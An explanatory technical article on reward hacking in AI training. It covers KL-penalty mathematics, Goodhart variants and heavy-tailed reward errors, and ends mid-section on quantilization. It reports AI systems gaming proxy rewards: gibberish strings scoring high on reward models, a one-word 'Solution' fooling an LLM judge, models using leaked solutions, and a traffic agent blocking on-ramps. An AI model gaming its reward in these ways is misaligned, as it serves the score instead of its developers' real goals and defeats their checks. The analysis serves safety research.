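# When known flaws in an objective are too costly to exploit, and when that stops holding

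## Flawed objectives and what it costs to exploit them

Machine-learning systems learn by raising a score, called the proxy reward. This score rarely captures exactly what the designer wants, which is called the true objective. A flaw is a region of behaviour where the proxy reward is high but the true objective isn't served. An exploit is a behaviour that collects reward in such a region, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. In both AI training and financial markets, some flaws remain unfixed and unexploited even though everyone involved knows about them, because exploiting them takes more effort or expense than the gain is worth.

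Starling 7B-alpha, a publicly available reward model (a neural network that scores a chatbot's answers), has one such flaw. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used a search algorithm to alter a string token by token (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write) and push Starling's score as high as possible. The best string scored 2.24, while answers from Llama 2-chat, the language model they took as the starting point, averaged 0.33. But Llama 2-chat gives that string a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸², so it will never turn up by chance. A model altered to write it in one answer out of a hundred would gain about 0.02 points of average reward. (The paper prints 0.026, but the two scores it reports imply 0.019.) For that small gain, the model would have to move a long way from its starting point. This is a calculation, not the result of a training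 run, but it shows how a known flaw can go unexploited when the gain is too small for the change required.

### Where the proxy reward comes from

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks this procedure into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Third, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

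The usual way to fit the reward model is the Bradley–Terry rule, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If the first answer scores one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Those choices cover only the answers that people compared, so the score of anything very different is an extrapolation, and a string like Starling's can go unnoticed there.

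For this reason developers often do not let the last step run freely. They keep a copy of the model as it was before optimization, the reference policy, and subtract a charge for moving away from it. The quantity that training raises is then the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If P(y) is the new model's probability of giving answer y, and Q(y) is the reference policy's, then

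KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

with the sum running over all possible answers. In words: take each answer, ask by what factor its probability has grown, take the logarithm, and average over the answers that the new model gives. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the reference policy gives A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. A new model that gives each half the time has a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or 1.61 nats. If B had started at one in a million, raising it to half would produce a divergence of 6.2 nats. Reducing B from 1% to zero produces only 0.01 nats. The divergence is therefore large mainly when the new model makes rare answers common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly says that the policy "must pay" to raise the probability of responses that were unlikely under the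 reference policy. If the new model gives the Starling string once in every hundred answers, the divergence is very nearly 0.01 × (1339.7 − 4.6), or 13.35 nats.

For mathematics and programming, a checking function can replace the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced this method as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An answer earns a fixed reward if it is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. For code, the check is often a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected result. The check doesn't require extrapolating from human preferences, and gibberish fails it. But it is narrow. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a reward for the final answer doesn't depend on how the model reached it, so a correct guess with invented reasoning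 can earn as much as a derivation.

The software around the check can also be exploited. *Avalon-M1* (2026), an account of a large training run, reports 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training tasks. In SWE-Gym, a public collection of programming problems, the project's version history exposed the finished solution. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats this as a separate category of reward hacking, in which the scoring rule may be reasonable but the environment leaves a way around the task. The remedy then is to repair the environment, whereas a bad scoring rule must be replaced.

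Optimization can leave the model unchanged. In best-of-n, a system draws n answers from an unaltered model, scores each one and returns the highest scorer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the divergence of best-of-n from the original model as ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0.64 nats for the best of four, 5.9 nats for the best of a thousand, and about 10 nats for the best of 60,000, the largest n they tried. Putting the Starling string in 1% of answers would take 13.35 nats, which by the same formula is the divergence from picking the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers. Kwa and colleagues make the related point that selecting for high reward yields far more reward than the string does at the same divergence.

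### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which have quite different implications for what more optimization will do.

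Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. Selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect for a proxy equal to the true objective plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The true objective's share of each extra point of proxy reward equals its variance divided by the sum of the two variances, so when the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. More proxy reward still brings more of the true objective, but less than the score suggests.

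That reassurance depends on the noise being the same for every action. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, describes a choice among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten.

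In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves outside the range where the proxy worked well. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. *Embedded Agency* adds that this kind is harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range. The Starling string is an extreme instance. A KL penalty mainly targets this variant, since it discourages outputs of kinds on which the reward model has little data.

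Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy correlates with the objective for a reason that optimization bypasses. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals that deliberately manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their experiments because they judged 2022 models too weak for such strategies, but they warned that their results might not hold once models were strong enough.

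### Four conditions

In practice, a flaw can meet some of these four conditions without meeting the others: it exists, the designer knows of it, the optimizer can reach it, and exploiting it yields a net gain.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that exploitable errors are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Reward hacking is a special case of this result.

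Finding an objective's flaws takes work, but designers can do it without any exploitation in training. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. One model put "sonder", a word coined in 2012, near the top, and also scored it well as the worst thing ever. The most probable answers from fine-tuned language models leaned towards "The" and "A". The comparison is loose, since a different prompt might have changed those answers, but it shows how far a reward model's favourites can lie from what language models write. For programming tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that an AI agent set to hunt for exploits found many that the developers had not observed during training.

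Training can exploit a flaw in an objective even when nobody knows the flaw is there. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, this reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". By the time anyone noticed, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% after the launch of GPT‑5.1.

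Reinforcement learning reinforces only what the model produces, so an exploit that never appears among the sampled answers earns no reward, however large that reward would have been. Whether an exploit is found also depends on the search method. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored above GPT-5's answers, but they needed a purpose-built search with no KL penalty, and random tokens scored badly.

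Some exploits are both easy to find and well rewarded. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model using a second language model as judge, which compared each answer with a reference solution and returned yes or no. On one set of questions, this judge returned yes to the single word "Solution" 69% of the time. The model being trained collapsed into producing similar openers, its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence surged. Because "Solution" is an ordinary way to begin an answer, the model could easily sample it, and the surge in divergence did not stop the model from exploiting the judge.

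This section covers flaws that the designer knows about but that the optimizer either cannot reach or would not benefit from exploiting.

### The break-even point

Write G for the gain from an exploit and C for its full cost in the same units. Exploitation pays when

G > C

and the margin, C − G, is what keeps the flaw idle while it stays positive. Under a KL penalty the inequality is literal, because training raises a single number that contains both the reward and the charge. Elsewhere it needs some translation, for instance from computing time into money.

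The costs, or frictions, of exploiting a flaw have several sources. A KL penalty lowers the policy's score as it moves away from the reference policy. Search takes samples and computation, since an exploit has to turn up at least once before training can reinforce it. Oversight adds an expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if detected.

Market frictions also limit arbitrage, which is buying something where it is cheap while selling the same thing, or a close equivalent, where it is expensive, and keeping the difference. If trading were free and riskless, competition for that profit would close the price gap, so a gap that traders know about and leave open suggests what economists call limits to arbitrage. Every trade has costs, and a trader who bets on a fall by selling borrowed shares also pays the lender a fee. The trader bears the risk that the gap will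 widen before it closes. Capital is also scarce, and money in one trade cannot fund another.

A positive margin can disappear if the gain rises or the KL penalty falls. If β is 0.01 points per nat, the penalty for the Starling string at one answer in a hundred is 0.13 points, and the gain is 0.019. The margin disappears if the string's lead over ordinary answers grows sevenfold, or if β drops to a seventh of its value. Developers sometimes remove the penalty entirely. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent large-scale training has succeeded without an explicit KL penalty. It adds that the penalty never repaired the proxy and only limited how far the policy could move.

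Loopholes can become easier to find even if the developers don't change the reward or the penalty. Arbital argues that a more powerful optimizer searches a larger space of options and so finds smaller loopholes.

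## How a KL penalty puts a price on rare behaviour

The policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty has an exact formula. The formula shows how often a fully optimized model would use an exploit, given how rare the exploit was at the start and how much extra reward it earns.

### The best policy under the penalty

As before, P(y) and Q(y) are the new policy's and the reference policy's probabilities of answer y. Writing r(y) for its proxy reward, training tries to maximize

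J(P) = Σ P(y) · r(y) − β · Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

and the policy with the highest J is

P\*(y) = Q(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Each answer's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), then divided by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call this exponential tilting.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(P\*(y)/Q(y)) + β ln Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the terms containing Q cancel, which leaves

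J(P) = β ln Z − β · KL(P‖P\*)

The first term doesn't depend on P. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when P and P\* are the same. So P\* is the only policy that maximizes J.

The rearranged formula also gives the penalty for making rare behaviour more common. If an answer becomes k times as common as it was under the reference policy, its penalty is β ln k points. At the optimum, reward minus this penalty is the same for every answer, because high-reward answers have become more common until the penalty cancels their advantage.

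Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

P\*(a) / P\*(b) = Q(a)/Q(b) · e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in diffusion models (the type behind many image generators), uses this ratio to explain how hacking arises. When a worse output has a higher proxy reward than a better one, the optimal policy shifts the odds towards the worse output, exponentially in the reward difference. A one-point difference multiplies the odds by 28 at β = 0.3 and by 22,000 at β = 0.1.

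### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The reference policy is the prior, e^(r/β) measures how strongly the reward favours each answer, and the optimal policy is the posterior. A large β makes the reward weak evidence, so the model stays near its prior. With no penalty, the prior has no effect, and the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answer.

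The protection works like the base rate in medical testing. Suppose one person in a million has a disease, and a positive test result is 22,000 times as likely in people who have it as in people who don't. Someone who tests positive still has only about a 2% chance of having the disease. A reward lead of 3 points at β = 0.3 multiplies the odds by the same factor, since e^(3/0.3) is about 22,000.

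Korbak and colleagues also use the Bayesian view to separate the failure of choosing the wrong target distribution from the failure to reach the target. An exploit that is common in P\* comes from choosing the wrong target, so a better optimizer would only reproduce it more faithfully.

### How common an exploit becomes

Now split all possible answers into two groups. The exploit has reference probability ε and earns Δ more points than anything else, and all other answers earn the same reward, which we can set to zero. Then Z = 1 − ε + εe^(Δ/β), and the exploit's share of the optimized model's answers is

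share = εe^(Δ/β) / (1 − ε + εe^(Δ/β))

Dymetman derives the same expression for the pass rate of a model that earns one point for passing a check and nothing for failing. The share reaches one half when the two parts of the denominator are equal, which happens at

Δ = β ln( (1 − ε)/ε )

The table gives the exploit's share when it leads by 3 points.

| β | Exploit starts at one in a million | Exploit starts at one in ten thousand |
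|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 99.7% |
| 0.15 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The half-way point rises only logarithmically as an exploit gets rarer, so rarity protects less than one might expect. At β = 0.3, an exploit that starts at one in a million takes half of all answers once its lead reaches 4.1 points, and one that starts at one in a billion does so at 6.2 points. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer adds only 2.1 points of protection, which a modest change in how the reward model scores the exploit could erase.

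The KL penalty also stops suppressing the exploit over a narrow range of β. In the one-in-a-million case, the exploit's share rises from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.26 to 0.19, a cut of about a quarter. The change is more abrupt for rarer exploits. For one that starts at one in a trillion, a 15% cut in β produces the same rise. A developer who lowers β in small steps may therefore see almost no sign of a very rare exploit until it is already common.

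The penalty also never removes an exploit entirely. At β = 0.3, using the exploit in every answer would add a penalty of 4.1 points for a gain of 3, a net loss of 1.1 points. But the optimized model still uses it in 2% of answers, 22,000 times as often as the reference policy did. For a chatbot that gives a billion answers, that is 20 million exploits. This happens because the first small departures from the reference policy add almost no penalty, so any positive Δ outweighs it.

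Some training methods lower the effective penalty without changing β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) studies "reference resets", in which the current model periodically replaces the reference policy. Each round of training multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β) again, so i rounds have the same optimum as one round with a penalty of β/i. In the example above, two rounds at β = 0.3 have the same optimum as one round at 0.15, and the exploit's share rises from 2% after the first round to 99.8% after the second.

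### Penalties in current use

Published values of β vary widely. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) uses 0.04 with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.001 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *iGRPO* (2026) reported only marginal gains from small positive values and described zero as simpler. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while Kimi's kept it to stabilise training.

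These values are small next to the rewards. Suppose a check pays one point for passing, β is 0.04, and the model cannot solve a problem honestly, so that only an exploit passes. At the optimum, the one-point lead multiplies the exploit's odds under the reference policy by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. The exploit will then make up most of the model's answers unless the reference policy produces it less than once in 72 billion answers. No realistic training run samples a single problem that often. So if training reaches the optimum, this penalty won't prevent any exploit that the run has a real chance of finding. Rarer exploits stay unused mainly because the run never finds them.

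The penalty's effect depends on the ratio of reward to β, which training software can change. GRPO draws a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight passes, its reward of 1 becomes an advantage of about 2.5, so training weighs β against a larger number than the designer specified.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when the penalty is weak, the optimum itself tends to concentrate on one kind of answer. At β = 0.001, a reward lead of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by about 22,000.

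Even so, penalties sometimes work well. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using a second language model as judge. Its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with one. The penalty helped a model a third of that size much less (24% with it, 21% without). When an exact check replaced the judge, the larger model did about equally well with and without the penalty, and the smaller one did worse with it. Penalties can help more than the formula suggests, plausibly in part because real runs stop well before the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping early.

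### The price of the Starling string

Kwa and colleagues found a string that exploits the Starling 7B-alpha reward model, but it is so improbable that a KL penalty can outweigh the reward from using it. As calculated earlier, using the string in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the reward by 0.019 points, or 0.026 by the paper's own figure. At β = 0.04, the penalty would be 0.53 points, about twenty times the larger gain.

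Almost all of this penalty comes from the string's improbability under Llama 2-chat, the reference policy. The search worked on strings of 133 tokens, so a log-probability of −1339.7 comes to about −10 nats per token, equivalent to a probability of one in 24,000 for each token. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the string is barely more probable than tokens drawn at random. The penalty adds up over tokens, which makes long gibberish about the most heavily penalised kind of exploit. The one-word answer "Solution", which fooled the language-model judge described earlier, incurs a small penalty by comparison.

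The reward is also small for such a large departure. Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 ordinary answers and found their rewards roughly normally distributed. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, exponential tilting raises the average reward by σ√(2·KL) points, which is 5.2σ at 13.35 nats. The string would do as well only if σ were below 0.005 points. This calculation extends the normal curve slightly beyond the range they sampled, but the gap between the two gains is very large.

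The break-even β for the string is about 0.0019, or 0.0014 with the smaller gain. Some current training uses a β below both values, although with other rewards. At β = 0.001, the string would do better than the average ordinary answer after the penalty, but some ordinary answers could still match or exceed it. The string's score of 2.24 minus a penalty of 1.34 leaves 0.90. An ordinary answer with a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰ would have a penalty of only 0.20, so it would match the string with a score of 1.1.

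Starling is an old, small reward model, dating from 2023 and with seven billion parameters. Kwa and colleagues also say they could not search all possible strings, so a better exploit may exist. The high-scoring gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found against a newer reward model suggests that Δ can be larger elsewhere. The measurement covers one string, one reward model and one reference policy, and it provides little evidence about exploits made of ordinary words.

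### Where training departs from the formula

All these calculations assume that training reaches the optimum. Dymetman points out that it may not, because the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or gradient-based training may fail to find it. In Dymetman's toy example, a model writes sequences of three tokens, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine sequences pass, and with a very small β the optimal policy would produce them in nearly their original proportions. But the model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot represent that policy. At β = 0.1 it produced a single sequence 97% of the time. An exploit that is easy to learn, such as a fixed phrase, could become more common than calculated in the same way.

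The software may also apply a different penalty from the one in the objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines common ways of estimating the divergence from samples. GRPO's usual method gives a biased gradient, so it doesn't optimize the intended objective. Another method, which adds the plain log-ratio of probabilities to the training loss, has an average gradient of exactly zero, so on average the penalty has no effect at any value of β. In the runs that stayed stable, models trained this way performed much like models trained without a penalty.

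*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested the formula in a setting small enough to calculate every probability. The researchers trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. Both answers earned the same reward, so the formula predicts that their relative odds will not change. Averaged over problems, the wrong answers began as 12.8% of accepted answers, and by the formula they should have stayed at that share.

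Without a penalty, the share of wrong answers fell to 2.5% when each was acceptable on only one problem. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, its share averaged 16%, ranging from 2% to 56% across ten runs, and it reached 100% under a simpler training algorithm. The cause is that all the problems share one set of weights, so accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. The pattern disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network.

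In the single-problem case, adding a penalty of β = 0.3 brought the exploit back to its predicted share. This was a bad result because training had been removing the exploit without the penalty, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. The network is far smaller than any language model, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to language models.

The prediction for equal rewards matters for hard tasks. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and cheats the check once in 1,000. Ten out of eleven passing answers are then exploits, and this stays true at the optimum for every β. The penalty still affects how often the model passes, but it does not favour the honest solution.

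### Exploits with different rewards

The share formula also assumes that all exploits earn one reward and all other answers earn another. Real answers vary in reward, so training can also raise the reward by making good ordinary answers more common, which reduces the exploit's share. In the one-in-a-million example at β = 0.2, if ordinary rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point, the exploit's share is 13% instead of 77%.

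When a policy has several exploits available, β determines which one dominates. Suppose a mild exploit starts at one in a thousand answers and scores 1 point more than ordinary answers, while a severe one starts at one in a billion and scores 3 points more. At β = 0.3, the mild exploit makes up 2.7% of answers and the severe one 0.002%. At β = 0.1, the severe exploit makes up 99.8%. A developer who tested only at the stronger penalty would see the mild exploit and have little reason to suspect the other. If rarer and rarer outputs offer large enough rewards, as in the heavy-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues analyse, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence.

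## When a KL penalty fails to price an exploit out

Whether a KL penalty can limit an exploit depends on how quickly rewards become rarer under the reference policy as they get larger. If they become rarer quickly, the penalty for reaching larger rewards grows along with the gain. Otherwise, a policy can gain more reward than it loses to the penalty by occasionally earning enormous rewards.

### Heavy-tailed errors

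A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

e^(sx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0

Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the true value of an answer plus an error, and prove four theorems about how the tails affect optimization under a KL penalty.

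By Theorem 1, if rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then some other distribution has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof constructs one. Choose a threshold t, scale up the outcomes above t until their combined probability is c/t, and scale down the rest to make room. Each outcome above t is worth more than t, so the average rises by at least about (c/t) × t, or c points. The divergence is roughly

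(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / P(X > t) )

Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product approaches zero as t rises. The table shows this for c = 10, which gives a gain of at least 10 points in every row.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if P(X > t) = 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if P(X > t) = e^−t (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
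| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, a larger β does not help. The formula for the best policy divides by Z, the average of e^(r/β) under the reference policy, and the heavy tail makes this average infinite for every β. No best policy then exists, because for any policy, another does better.

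Theorem 2 covers light tails, where limiting the divergence also limits the average reward, and the gain approaches zero as the divergence does. Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result to language models, assuming that the reward depends only on the finished text. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, the average true value returns to the reference policy's level as the divergence approaches zero, but the proxy reward can still rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

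The theorems prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think a real run would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which might also improve the true value. They see more danger in training that adjusts β to hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once the average reward is large, the policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can stay at the target by letting the quality of its answers fall.

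Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, in which a weaker penalty is better. If the error X and the true value V are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the best policy rises without limit as β falls to zero. This happens because the tilting factor e^((V+X)/β) splits into e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), so with independence the policy shifts towards high true value exactly as it would if there were no error.

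Whether the error is independent of true value matters as much as the tails do. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with a true value between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. Both tails are light, and the error averages zero at every level of true value. But a very high score nearly always comes from an answer with a true value between −1 and 1 and a large error, so even the most extreme selection leaves the average true value no higher than 1.

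### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked approximately normally distributed, like Starling's scores for the 16,000 ordinary answers mentioned earlier. One outlier made Starling's scores for random strings harder to classify, though a standard estimate of tail weight was consistent with a light tail.

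A sample of 16,000 is too small to show much about outcomes rarer than about one in 16,000, and heavy tails cause problems at outcomes far rarer than that. The researchers therefore also searched directly for high-scoring strings, but the best one's reward was too small to offset its improbability, as calculated earlier. Neither test measures the error itself. A light-tailed total reward suggests a light-tailed error if the error is independent of true value, but in real reward models it probably isn't. Kwa and colleagues suspect this dependence is why earlier experiments found overoptimization anyway, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain RLHF's success.

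Bounding the reward rules out the heavy-tailed case. For example, researchers training agents on Atari games often clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But if the true objective is itself heavy-tailed, clipping distorts it. A trading agent trained on clipped profits can get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. The bound must also apply to each answer's reward. If it applies only to the average, the policy can reach the maximum through rare, extreme exploits and gains nothing from doing better on its other answers.

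A pass/fail check is bounded by construction, so this problem cannot arise. But the KL penalty can still be too weak to prevent exploits at the values of β in current use, as calculated earlier.

### Penalties that grow faster with rarity

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more common an answer has become. Chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(y)² / Q(y) − 1

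In the earlier example, raising an output's probability from one in a million to one half gives a KL divergence of 6.2 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000. If the output starts at one in a billion, the KL divergence rises only to 9.7 nats, while the chi-squared divergence rises to 250 million. Making the output a thousand times rarer therefore increases the KL penalty by about half but multiplies the chi-squared penalty by a thousand. This difference in growth matters more than the absolute values, which are not directly comparable because a developer would choose a different β for each penalty.

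*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason to prefer the steeper χ² penalty. A reward model learns from answers the reference policy wrote, so its average error on those answers is small. When the policy moves, the reward model's average error on the new policy's answers is at most about the original root-mean-square error times √(1 + χ²). A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a similar limit, because an answer too rare to appear in the data can become common while raising the KL divergence only slightly.

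Huang and colleagues propose adding a chi-squared term to the KL penalty. At the optimum, an answer's probability can then grow by a factor of at most roughly 1 + R/β, where R is the range of rewards, compared with e^(R/β) under KL alone. The exploit from the previous section starts at one in a million answers and leads by 3 points. At β = 0.3, it grows to 2% of answers under the KL penalty alone. With the added term, their formula gives about nine in a million.

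The cap applies equally to good answers. If a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, and a check awards one point for success, the combined penalty at β = 0.04 limits the success rate to about one in 440. Developers who want a model to learn things it can rarely do would have to set β far lower, which would also allow rare exploits to become more common.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea by changing one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on human preferences without a separate reward model. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to write summaries and used GPT-4o to compare these with a baseline. With β at 0.05 and one pass through the data, the two methods were about equal, with the new method winning 56.5% of comparisons and DPO 55.8%. After four passes, the new method won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. With β at 0.005 and four passes, the figures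 were 51.6% and 0.5%. The new method adds a term to the penalty, so it is more restrictive at the same β. Its best result was within the margin of error of DPO's, but a badly chosen β or overlong training did it much less harm.

### Proxies that correlate with the true objective

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a guarantee from a measurable property of a proxy, its correlation with the true reward. They observe that designers choose proxies that work for familiar behaviour. In traffic with human drivers, for instance, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the situations and actions that occur under a base policy, which serves as the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

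Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. Then for any policy that stays within situations and actions the base policy can reach,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the true gain is at least 0.38. If the divergence were 250,000, as it is for the rare output above, the proxy gain would have to exceed 300 standard deviations for the formula to guarantee any improvement. The guarantee requires an estimate of r, which designers can't calculate exactly without knowing the true reward.

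The chi-squared divergence here compares the policies' occupancy measures, that is, how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there. The usual RLHF penalty compares only the choices made in each situation. The two are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer, but they can differ greatly over many steps. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step makes nearly the same choices as the base policy, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty based on choices alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

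In all five environments used to test the penalties, optimizing the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking. In the traffic simulator, for example, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move faster. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method (higher is better).

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on choices | χ² on choices | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
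|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | as for choices | as for choices |

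In glucose control, penalizing occupancy produced nearly all of the improvement, and the choice between KL and chi-squared made little difference. Chi-squared had a large advantage only for the tomato-watering robot. For the chatbot, an ordinary KL penalty already prevented most of the damage. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which a developer would not have.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Solving for that worst case gives a tighter guarantee:

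true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the example above, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.38 to 0.41. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, with comparable true reward. The better worst-case results are partly expected, because their method optimizes for them. They also found that the earlier method gave too little training to a second network, which estimates how much more often the new policy visits each situation than the base policy does. As a result, policies still entered situations that the base policy never visited, where a correlation measured under the base policy implies nothing about the true reward. Training the network for longer reduced these visits.

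### Capping how common a behaviour can become

Another approach directly limits how much an exploit's probability can increase, however large the reward. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this approach, called quantilization, in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

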